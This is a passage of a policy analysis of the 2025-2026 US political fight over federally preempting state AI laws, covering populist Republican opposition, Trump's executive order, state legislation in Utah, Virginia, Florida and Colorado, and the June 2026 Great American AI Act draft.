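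The dispute was limited to AI. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis attacked Trump's AI policy for months while playing golf with him and supporting him on redistricting, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump and DeSantis lock horns in GOP split over AI*.

### China and the companies

On September 4, 2025, the heads of several large technology companies dined with Trump in Washington. Sam Altman of OpenAI thanked him for being "such a pro-business, pro-innovation president," and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to Trump. Earlier that day, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had attacked the same industry at the National Conservatism Conference, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. Hawley criticized transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to outgrow human limits, which he thinks drives Silicon Valley. He said America was "founded on the idea of the common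 man" and that AI threatened the common man's worth and liberty (Hawley's office, *ICYMI*, 2025).

The White House talked mostly about the AI race. In December 2025 Trump wrote that the United States was "beating ALL COUNTRIES" in AI but would not stay ahead if 50 states had a say in the rules, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*. A month later David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised him on AI, warned that the country could lose its lead through too much "pessimism", according to Bove (2026), *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. Vice President JD Vance called AI a national security imperative because of China's investments in it.

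The populists also took the threat from China seriously. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before Congress turned to rules at home. Curi (2026) quotes his terms in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*: "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology." DeSantis proposed barring Florida's government from using Chinese AI tools such as DeepSeek.

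Populist conservatives disagreed with the White House about how to compete with China. If the United States can slow China by withholding chips, it can regulate its own companies without falling behind. A supporter of preemption could answer that export controls only delay China, which is learning to make its own chips, so American companies still need to move quickly. But the White House did not consistently prioritize competition with China. In November 2025, in the same week that Trump asked for preemption in the defense bill, its legislative office reportedly opposed the GAIN AI Act, according to Transformer's *Preemption isn't looking any better second time round*. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China.

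### States' rights

Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia argued that states should keep the power to make their own laws. When she discovered the moratorium in June 2025, she called it "a violation of state rights" and said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, according to Fox News. Two days later, while presiding over a House hearing on AI, she described it as "a pause for 10 years in federalism," MeriTalk reported. In November she wrote that federalism must be preserved and that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else for the benefit of their state," according to a newsletter by The Hill reposted on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025).

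This objection is about who decides, so no federal law that overrides the states could satisfy it. A strong law would at most answer her worry about AI's unknown capabilities, and only if Congress kept updating it.

DeSantis's argument sounded similar but was more flexible. In December 2025 he wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action," but conceded that Congress "could, theoretically," do so, according to Route Fifty's *'AI Week' crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025). He complained that Congress had offered no "coherent regulatory scheme" and wanted only to stop the states from acting for ten years, which he called an "AI amnesty." He made the same objection in June 2026, when he heard that the White House was trying to revive preemption. Overriding the states "without enacting a sensible federal framework," he wrote, would be "just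 an amnesty for Big Tech," according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026).

States' rights gave Republicans a respectable way to oppose Trump, but few leading populists relied on that argument alone. The best-known governor to make it still allowed for a federal override. Greene, who was less open to one, gave up her seat in January 2026.

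### Distrust of the technology companies

Populist conservatives' distrust of the industry predates any preemption bill. In an early 2025 interview with The New York Times, Bannon called Marc Andreessen and other investors who had begun supporting Trump "100 percent oligarchs" who "believe in technofeudalism," according to Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting': Bannon scorches billionaire MAGA devotees in NYT interview*. He thought they had joined the movement only because it was winning. In September 2026 he shared a stage with Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore."

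DeSantis called the override of state AI laws "a subsidy to Big Tech" that "lets technology companies run wild." No money would change hands, but the override would spare companies the cost of following state rules, and the public would bear any harm those rules had prevented. He also said the country would let a "handful of tech companies" drive the train while everyone else was "just along for the ride," according to the Florida public radio station WUSF (2025).

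Populist conservatives also worried about censorship, because many Republicans believe that social media companies suppressed their views. This is presumably why Senator Blackburn listed conservatives among the people the moratorium would expose to harm. Trump shared this worry and asked for a federal standard that "prevents censorship."

Trump and DeSantis disagreed about what would make AI "woke." Supporters of preemption expected laws on algorithmic discrimination in Colorado and California to push companies toward "woke" answers. DeSantis blamed the companies. "Their muscle memory is to be woke," he said, according to Orlando Weekly. "They don't need California to tell them." Trump's position implies that preemption would protect conservatives, but if DeSantis is right, it would remove a protection instead.

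DeSantis overrated states' power to make chatbots treat conservatives fairly, though. In 2024, in a case over Florida's own social media law, the Supreme Court signaled that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show. A state law requiring fair treatment from chatbots would probably run into the same First Amendment problem.

A strong federal law would ease the populists' distrust only if they believed that the companies had not written it. They would also care who enforced it. If a single federal agency were in charge, enforcement would depend on whichever president the industry was courting, and the September 2025 dinner gave the populists reason to want state attorneys general as a backup.

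Hawley opposed the moratorium, but his own remedies are mostly federal, which shows that this strand of opposition does not require any attachment to the states. In *Hawley Op-Ed* (Hawley, 2026), headlined "AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It", his office lists six of his AI bills, on subjects including chatbots for children, companies' liability for defective AI, layoffs, and government testing of advanced models.

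### Children and families

The populists agreed on protecting children more than on anything else. When DeSantis presented his AI proposals in December 2025, he told the story of a mother whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal*. Hawley predicted that the industry would keep trying "to stop the states from protecting children, from empowering parents," McCarthy reported for the Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site.

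Sacks replied that the administration would not challenge state child-safety laws. A White House official went further, saying the White House "has never told a State that it cannot enact child safety protections." Yet the White House reportedly worked to stop DeSantis's bill, which would have given parents more control over their children's use of chatbots. The official's claim and this report can both be true, since the bill also covered AI therapy and the use of people's likenesses, but the protections for children failed with the rest of the bill.

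A strong federal law that covered chatbots and left parents free to sue would mostly resolve this objection, but not the wider worry about family life. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026), an essay in The American Conservative, describes a camp of "Skeptics," drawn largely from religious and populist conservatives, who fear what AI will do to families and local communities as well as to children. A rule about minors' accounts would not affect adults who choose a chatbot's company over their neighbors'.

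### Jobs

At the same 2025 conference, Hawley warned that AI could push aside truckers, cashiers and entry-level professionals while "tech barons" grew richer. "The most powerful people in America will be more powerful than ever," he said, in what UnHerd (2025) called one of his most forceful attacks on Silicon Valley. DeSantis said in his last state-of-the-state address, in January 2026, that AI "threatens to upend key parts of our economy," according to Insurance Journal's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on 'Real Perils' of AI, Data Centers* (2026). Bannon warned Trump about the political risk. AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025), summarizing an Axios report, describes a worry among Trump's supporters that AI could ruin the working-class voters who elected him.

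Vance responded that AI would make workers more productive instead of replacing them. The populists had not agreed on a remedy. Nicastro thinks their labor proposals are vague because the subject is uncomfortable for Republicans, who usually oppose telling businesses whom to employ.

Fear of job loss stirred up voters more than it justified keeping state laws, because few of those laws protect jobs. That fear would remain even if Congress passed a strong law on children and dangerous models. Only an employment law could address it, and even Hawley's bill on layoffs would mainly require companies to report them.

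### Standard first, override second

Michael Toscano, who runs the Family First Technology Initiative at the Institute for Family Studies, proposed terms for a settlement in *Deciding our AI Future*. He wrote the American Thinker article while House leaders were trying to put preemption in the defense bill. He argued that Republican leaders "should not preempt state AI laws until a federal standard is in place." He said opponents were "willing to trade certain state-level authorities in return for even stronger federal regulations," as long as Congress reached them through open debate. He cited his institute's polling, which found more Trump supporters against the defense-bill plan than for it.

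Toscano conceded that both sides wanted a federal standard. He objected to the order of events and to the method, which he described as a "backroom deal" among the White House, congressional leaders and lobbyists. The text of the proposal was still secret when he wrote.

It matters whether state laws are blocked before or after national rules pass, because a Republican Congress would find it awkward to pass rules weaker than those already in force in Republican states. Some AI experts told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the administration was fighting state laws so that its own national framework would be held to a lower standard. If so, blocking state laws first would have taken away the populists' leverage before negotiations over the framework began.

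Preemption's supporters reasonably answered that requiring a federal standard first could mean preemption never happens, because any group that likes the state laws can keep them by blocking the standard. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, saw congressional Democrats in that position, since they could probably get whatever law was available before the midterms on better terms afterward. In the meantime, the companies would remain subject to state law.

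### The reply to the populists

Supporters of blocking state laws replied most pointedly that Democratic states would write the rules if Congress did not. When his compromise collapsed in July 2025, Cruz blamed Governor Newsom of California, among others, and Trump wrote that many of the 50 states were "bad actors." Your Observer, a Florida newspaper, ran an opinion piece arguing that a federal rule would keep California from gaining "de facto power" over AI across the country. Mark Jamison of the free-market American Enterprise Institute asked why DeSantis, a governor known for trusting markets, was "drifting toward the regulatory reflexes" of California, Colorado, Illinois and New York (Jamison, 2025).

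DeSantis said he didn't want California to do "woke" things either, "but that's not a reason to take away Florida's rights." This is a good objection to a blanket moratorium, which would have suspended Florida's laws along with California's. It does not address the stronger argument for overriding state laws, that companies will apply California's rules in Florida anyway. A conservative who cares about that should want Congress to override only the outlier laws.

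The administration did not draw that distinction and had called the Republican bill in Utah "unfixable." An administration official told The Daily Signal that the White House science office opposes state AI laws because it believes they harm technology companies, a reason that applies equally to Utah and California. Toscano interpreted the pressure on Republican states as a warning against anything "that would make the AI companies unhappy."

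Some Republicans attributed the revolt to ambition. A party operative in Florida told the Washington Examiner that DeSantis, who will leave office in January 2027, was acting with the 2028 presidential race in mind. Leicht expected him and Hawley to run against Vance as skeptics of the technology industry. DeSantis's allies denied the charge. He may well have been thinking of 2028, but ambitious politicians choose causes they expect voters to like, so his ambition would not make the opposition less real.

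Sacks offered a different explanation, suggesting in September 2026 that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had renewed calls for AI rules, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Industry money did support the populists' side of the argument. Public First Action announced a $15 million campaign in July 2026 to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*), and Anthropic gave the group $40 million. But Bannon, Greene and Hawley had all spoken out by the end of summer 2025, long before that campaign, so it may have widened the revolt but cannot have started it.

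### The balance of power in 2026

The administration's technology advisers began 2026 with the advantage. Leicht called Trump's December 2025 order a victory for the "accelerationists," who want AI built as fast as possible, over the objections of the populist right. Perrotta (2026) reports in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* that the journalist Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell told Bannon on his show in January that four coalitions were competing for the president's attention and three of them opposed the accelerationists. Still, most Republicans in Congress favored a single, light national rule, and DeSantis's bill failed in the Florida House. Trump did make a concession on electricity, one of DeSantis's themes, when he announced a plan at his State of the Union address to keep AI from raising household rates.

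Sacks left his White House post on March 26, 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that he had used up the 130 days that a special government employee may serve. Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026) adds that he had spoken out about the Iran war a few weeks before. The evidence suggests that his departure was not a populist win. He became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers alongside Michael Kratsios, who also supported preemption, and Zuckerberg joined the same council. The White House had asked Congress for a national standard six days before Sacks left, and it did not withdraw the request. The populists' most visible opponent had left the White House, but its policy had not changed.

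By June, populist conservatives had been more successful at blocking preemption than at shaping policy. Leading members of both parties attacked the House's draft preemption bill, according to Fortune (2026). The White House was by then offering online-safety laws in exchange for preemption, a more generous approach than the 2025 attempt to override state laws without them. DeSantis argued that Republicans were also losing politically. The Western Journal's *Ron DeSantis Calls Out Fellow Republicans for an AI Blunder* reproduces a post in which he wrote that they had let Democrats "capitalize on public concern about the power and influence of Big Tech," and that letting "transhumanists in Silicon Valley" do as they pleased was not "a politically viable approach."

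The populists also gained a hearing in places close to power. Hawley opened the 2026 gala of American Compass, a populist think tank with ties to Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, with a speech to about 500 guests that the group has published. On September 9, Joe Allen, a critic of transhumanism, debated the technology investor Joe Lonsdale before a hard-right audience in Dallas and called data centers an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants." Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, judged that Allen's side won. One debate audience is weak evidence of what Republicans in general think, but Allen's line shows how easily a populist could work AI into a campaign speech about immigration.

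Trump did not move with them and still opposed regulation in mid-September, when Congress had no consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In October, Politico described Hawley's push as exposing a Republican split, according to the summary in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

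The populist right also lacked money of its own. *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute (Gage, 2026), found no super PAC spending by "MAGA Populists" in the 2026 elections, while groups on both sides of the AI debate courted Republican candidates who shared their views. It is also uncertain which camp some conservative groups belong to. Nicastro describes Alliance for a Better Future as a socially conservative policy group and quotes one of its advisers in his account of the Skeptics, but Gage calls it pro-AI and an ally of the industry's main super PAC. The group spent $810,000 supporting Senator Susan Collins, who had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium.

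## Did states keep passing AI laws under presidential pressure?

States passed AI laws in the first half of 2026 at close to the previous year's pace, and Republican-run states were about as likely to do so as Democratic ones. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 voided no state law, but it gave legislative leaders in Virginia and Florida a reason to shelve bills. In Utah, the White House intervened directly against a Republican's bill. Colorado weakened its AI law after the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it, but the state's legislators had already been trying to revise the law for two years.

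### What Trump ordered

Trump made it federal policy to seek a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI, according to the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He gave federal agencies several ways to press states to conform:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy.
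- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It had to include any that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" or that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information.
- Commerce also had 90 days to make the states on that list ineligible for part of their BEAD broadband grants. The threat covered "non-deployment" funds, the money left over once a state has paid for its internet connections.
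- All agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that passed conflicting laws, unless those states agreed not to enforce them while receiving the money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override them.

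Trump exempted state laws on child safety, data centers, and state governments' own use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the bill that his advisers were to draft for Congress, so Commerce could still put such laws on its list. The White House also said, as Levy reports, that it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, but the order did not include that promise.

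Because the president's policy is not federal law, the order "cannot itself invalidate state statutes," as the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) notes. To void a state law, the task force must persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute or regulation. Until a judge agrees, companies have to obey the state law, as another firm, Baker Botts, advised its clients. The Washington Legal Foundation adds that each lawsuit can challenge only one law. Congress created the BEAD broadband program, so Trump could tell Commerce to withhold its money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

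The Justice Department formed its task force on time, but Commerce and the FTC missed their deadline of March 11, 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that Commerce had published neither its list nor its broadband rules. Commerce still had published neither by June 22, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, and the FCC was left waiting because its own deadline depends on the list. In July, the FTC asked for public comment on its statement. As of mid-June, Levy had found no sign that the administration had withheld money from any state.

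The delay made the threat less credible, but it also left legislators guessing which bills might cost their state a grant.

### The number of new laws

Scott Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that states had passed slightly fewer new AI laws than by the same point in 2025, and that many fewer states had passed any. Brennen directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, which counts state technology laws.

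| | By July 1, 2025 | All of 2025 | By July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 159 | 109 |
| States enacting at least one | 39 | 46 | 29 |
| Data center laws enacted | 27 | 37 | 28 |

The legislative calendar explains much of the drop, though Brennen suggests that federal pressure may also have kept some states from acting. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. By CCIA's count, Texas and North Dakota passed 22 AI laws in the first part of 2025, more than the total decline of 12. Ten of the other states without a new law were still in session on July 1.

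Party control made little difference. Brennen found that 61 percent of states where Republicans hold the governorship and both legislative chambers had enacted an AI law in 2026, compared with 69 percent of states where Democrats do. Those shares work out to 14 of 23 Republican states and 11 of 16 Democratic ones. Leaving out Republican-controlled Texas, Montana and North Dakota would raise the Republican share to 14 of 20, or 70 percent.

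The size of a state's broadband grant did not predict whether it passed AI laws either. States that had passed AI laws by July had an average BEAD grant of $742 million, compared with $921 million for states that had not. Counting California, which passed its AI laws later in the year, among the states that acted cuts the gap by about half. Texas, which has the largest grant and held no regular session, probably accounts for the rest.

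Legislators, including Republicans, also introduced more AI bills than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy. But the number of laws passed is weak evidence of commitment. Many AI laws create study committees or guidelines for schools, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Only 26 of the 136 AI laws that MultiState, a tracking firm, counted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies, according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026). (Brennen's total for that year is higher because Brennen and MultiState count differently.)

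### Chatbots and frontier developers

Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, are better evidence because they impose duties on companies. In 2025, only California and New York passed such laws. In the first half of 2026, fourteen states did, eight under Republican control and six under Democratic control. Georgia's Republican governor, Brian Kemp, signed one in May, according to LexBlog (2026). Most of these laws require companies to warn users that the chatbot is not human, and to guard against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Republican bills more often required companies to check ages and give parents control than Democratic bills did.

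These laws show demand in both parties, but passing them took little defiance of Trump, who had exempted child safety from the override he wanted. He had also exempted data centers, and states passed 28 laws on them. Brennen thinks the exemptions may have encouraged legislators to choose these subjects, although both would have drawn attention anyway.

Illinois took a greater risk by passing a bill that requires frontier developers to plan against catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. California and New York already required such plans, but Illinois added yearly audits by an independent firm. The bill passed almost unanimously, so most Republicans in the legislature backed a kind of law that the White House opposes. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," the bill's sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, told Levy. The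 bill had become law by October, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared the three states' rules.

All three of those states have Democratic governors and legislatures. Connecticut, also Democratic, adopted only protections for frontier developers' employees who report dangers. No Republican state has passed a full frontier law, though Utah came closest.

### Utah: a memo from the White House

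Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator and former Google employee, introduced HB 286 in the Utah House in 2026. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report incidents, set civil penalties for violations, and protected whistleblowers. A House committee approved it unanimously.

White House officials spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop it and suggested no changes that would make it acceptable, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They then sent Kirk Cullimore, the state Senate's Republican majority leader, a one-sentence memo dated February 12, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which gave no legal argument. Days later the state House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*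 (2026).

Federal pressure is the best explanation for this retreat, since Utah's leaders mostly repeated the White House's reasons. Senator Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when asked, according to KUER (2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand those concerns. Utah's Republican leaders also had their own objection, that regulating AI development might drive companies abroad. Fiefia answered that his bill left development alone and asked companies only "how you're going to keep our kids safe."

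The White House stopped one Utah AI bill, but the state's legislators kept advancing others. The House passed another of Fiefia's bills, which would require companion chatbots to remind minors every hour that they are not talking to a person, as the invented chatbot law would. Cullimore, who had received the memo, won unanimous Senate approval for a bill applying defamation law to AI-generated content, according to Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*.

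### Virginia: broadband money

Virginia is an example of how the order could influence a Democratic state without a lawsuit or a phone call. Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the technology committee in the House of Delegates, required that AI bills in 2026 not conflict with the state's consumer data law, require unbudgeted state spending, or endanger the broadband grant. His committee postponed most of the bills until 2027.

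Those bills included Democratic and Republican measures on children's use of chatbots and a Democratic one that would have barred health insurers from relying solely on AI to decide claims. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democratic delegate, had expected her chatbot bill to be safe because Trump had exempted child safety. Then she learned that the White House opposed the Utah bill, which also dealt with child safety, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026).

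Hayes told WHRO (*Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia*, 2026) that $1.48 billion was at stake. That is about the size of Virginia's whole BEAD grant, but the order threatened only the non-deployment part. In February he had said more than $800 million was at risk, a figure Cardinal News (2026) also uses. Even that smaller loss was uncertain, because Commerce had not said which laws it considered onerous.

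Federal pressure was the reason legislators gave most often, and Governor Abigail Spanberger's office also mentioned the risk to the grant. But Hayes also thought many of the bills were premature and badly designed, and said, "We're not in the business of passing ideas. We're passing law." His other two tests had nothing to do with Trump. Senator Saddam Salim, the Democrat who sponsored the insurance bill, said in February that the concerns about funding were real, but by May he was calling the order a "smoke screen" for legislators who were moving too slowly.

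Other states' actions lend some support to Salim's later view, since many went ahead with AI legislation even with broadband grants at stake. The order seems to have mattered most where a committee chair was already inclined to wait. Virginia's legislators did vote unanimously for an AI safety advisory board and for programs against AI fraud, but these measures put few duties on AI companies.

### Florida: a Speaker who agreed with Trump

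Governor Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights" would have required companies to get a parent's consent before letting a minor talk to a companion chatbot, and to remind users that the chatbot is not human. Companies could have been fined up to $50,000. The Republican-led Florida Senate passed the bill on March 4 with only two members opposed, both Republicans, according to Caputo (2026), in *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*. The House never took it up.

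DeSantis then added AI to the agenda of a special session in April, but no House member filed a version of the chatbot bill. The Senate passed it again, 37 to 1. The one opponent, Republican Erin Grall, objected that it "weakens protections for parents," according to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026).

House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican, said DeSantis was "not wrong" to want to protect children but that Trump had made AI a federal matter. The administration had contacted Perez about the bill, so the White House probably influenced the result. It is less clear whether the bill would have passed without that pressure. The two chambers were feuding so badly that they had barely begun to negotiate a budget, and on the first day of the special session Perez also rejected DeSantis's proposal on school vaccine exemptions, which was unrelated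 to federal AI policy. Perez was willing to defy the governor on several subjects and might have blocked this bill anyway, but Trump's order let him do so without appearing to oppose child safety.

Florida did pass a law in 2026 that makes large data centers pay for their own electricity and water, a subject Trump had exempted.

### Colorado: a lawsuit against a law already in trouble

Trump singled out only one state law in his order, Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which imposes duties on discrimination. xAI sued to block the act on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to LawFuel.

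The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it forced companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes, yet exempted systems that discriminate to increase "diversity." The department did not argue that Colorado was interfering with interstate commerce, the first ground Trump had listed in his order. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement also did not mention the new task force.

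On the day the department joined the case, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement. A magistrate judge granted a joint request for the pause three days later, but no judge decided whether the act was constitutional. The Washington Legal Foundation still counts the case as the task force's first win.

The legislature replaced the act within weeks. The new law, SB 26-189, requires companies to give consumers notice and certain rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. Polis signed it on May 14.

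Most of the pressure for this change came from within Colorado. Polis had signed the 2024 act with misgivings and had supported the federal moratorium. Technology companies warned that the act would drive business out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Legislators failed to agree on a revision in 2025 and instead postponed the act from February to June 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a working group of lawmakers, officials and other interested parties began drafting a replacement in autumn 2025 and published a proposal on March 17, 2026. xAI sued three weeks later.

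The lawsuit probably changed the bargaining. Until April, legislators who liked the 2024 act could reject a compromise and let the act take effect on June 30. Once Weiser agreed not to enforce it, rejecting a compromise might have left Colorado with no rules in force. Representative Javier Mabrey, who wanted much stronger protections, voted for the replacement "because some regulation is better than none," according to 710 KNUS's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*.

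The replacement passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1. Republicans held 22 of the 65 House seats and 12 of the 35 Senate seats, so at least 14 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators voted for it. These are among the most lopsided votes on any AI law of 2026, but the parties may have had different goals. Republicans could support the bill to repeal a stricter law, while Democrats could support it to preserve part of that law. In the same session, Colorado's legislators also passed a chatbot bill and two bills on AI in health care.

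Other states had also begun giving up on broad laws against AI discrimination before Trump signed his order. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, had twice failed to pass a comprehensive AI bill. In November 2025 he said he would narrow his next one to employment, because protections there "are the ones that we can get now," according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in ‘26*. Federal pressure may have made legislators less likely to try again, but governors had already derailed the original bills.

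### The state of the laws in December 2026

A year after Trump issued his order to check state AI laws, CCIA, one of the main lobbies for a single national rule, was still reporting growth in those laws. The trade group, which had valued preemption at $600 billion, published its review of the year on December 1. Nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 had considered AI bills, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). California had enacted several more laws, on chatbots and on digital replicas of people. CCIA complained that state requirements were becoming more fragmented, and it expected more of them in 2027.

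Some of the shelved bills will return. Hayes has promised new AI rules for Virginia's 2027 session, including limits on chatbots for young people. The prospects are worse in Florida, because Sam Garrison, the Republican in line to succeed Perez as Speaker, also wants Congress to act first. Colorado's new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The suit was still pending when Polis signed the law, although EPIC thought the rewritten law might leave xAI with little to sue over.

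## What happened when preemption came with federal safety rules?

In 2026 supporters of preemption began offering federal rules in return for overriding state AI laws, and the opposition divided. Several groups that had fought a broad override praised or endorsed a federal bill after its sponsors limited the override to subjects the bill regulated. Unions and civil-rights groups still opposed any preemption. The breadth of the override seems to have mattered more than the strength of the federal rules. A June draft put extensive duties on AI companies but drew quick rejections, while a July rewrite with a much narrower override won over some of its critics.

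### The White House framework and Senator Blackburn's bill

On March 20 the White House gave Congress a framework that covered child safety, privacy, copyright and liability as well as preemption. It wanted a law by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary, *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*.

The White House offered little in return for barring states from regulating AI development. The ban would probably have overridden California's SB 53 without replacing it with a federal requirement to publish safety plans.

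At about the same time, Senator Blackburn released a 291-page discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum classes it as a broad proposal for a national AI framework, rather than a bill on a single subject such as chatbots or financial scams. By June she was negotiating a shorter package with the White House that paired the three-year override with laws on online safety and voice cloning. It would have given parents and musicians national laws on the subjects they cared about most, while unions, civil-rights groups and AI safety groups would have lost state laws without gaining anything in return.

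Democrats were open to negotiating. A week after the framework came out, Senator Cantwell, who had led the fight against the moratorium, told AI & Tech Brief (*Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, 2026) that she was "committed" to developing a federal standard. She wanted it to make AI "safe to use, reliable when it matters most, respectful of people's work." Her list of requirements was much longer than the White House's, but her support for a federal standard confirms that in 2025 she objected to blocking state laws without federal rules to replace them.

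### The June draft: three years, development only

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, joined by two more members from each party, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Under the draft, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Development meant what a company does before releasing a model, such as training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

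The clause exempted generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, and any rule on activities after a model is on the market. The hypothetical chatbot law would have survived, because hourly reminders and parental consent concern how a company offers its product. Most of a lawsuit like Megan Garcia's over her son's death could still have gone ahead. The draft also had no equivalent of the "undue or disproportionate burden" test that had caused the Blackburn-Cruz compromise to fail a year earlier.

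The boundary would still have caused disputes. If a state required companies to train their chatbots not to discuss suicide methods with minors, for example, it would be regulating both the product and its development. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the boundary to be hard to draw for any law that requires changes to a model before release.

Trahan's office listed the laws it expected the bill to preempt, including California's AB 2013, which makes developers post summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated content. The office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," but Roll Call pointed out that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave those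 state laws alone. The text does not support that reading, because the laws regulate development and the draft's "Federalization" section bars states from keeping such laws in effect.

In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Twice a year, licensed outside auditors would have checked whether each company's plan was good enough and whether the company followed it. Companies could have owed up to $1 million a day for a violation, and state attorneys general could have sued to collect it. Employees fired for reporting violations could have won reinstatement and double back pay.

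Obernolte and Trahan had taken most of these duties from the state laws they proposed to displace, so frontier developers would have faced roughly the same requirements. But the draft weakened some of the duties. New York and Illinois require companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The draft allowed 15 days, as California does, and would have overridden the shorter state deadlines.

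The audits were stronger than anything in California or New York, but companies would have been under them for only about two years. The audits did not have to begin until a year after enactment, and the audit section expired after three years, along with the override of state frontier laws.

Outside frontier safety, the draft offered little in exchange for preempting state laws. In place of the training-data law, it offered a pilot program to design a documentation template, whose suggested contents included a model's name, release date and supported languages. In place of the watermarking rule, it offered voluntary federal guidelines. Musicians who wanted to know whether a company had trained on their songs would have lost a legal requirement and received almost nothing in its place.

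Outside its preemption clause, the draft also displaced some state law by shielding licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had audited. Victims could have sued an auditor only in federal court and only for death or serious injury, and they would have had to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

### Who rejected the June draft

ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake" and said the bill turned a floor into a ceiling. Before the draft came out, his group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats who were not sponsors rejected the draft within hours, and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Twelve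 days later, 203 state legislators asked Congress to drop the preemption clause.

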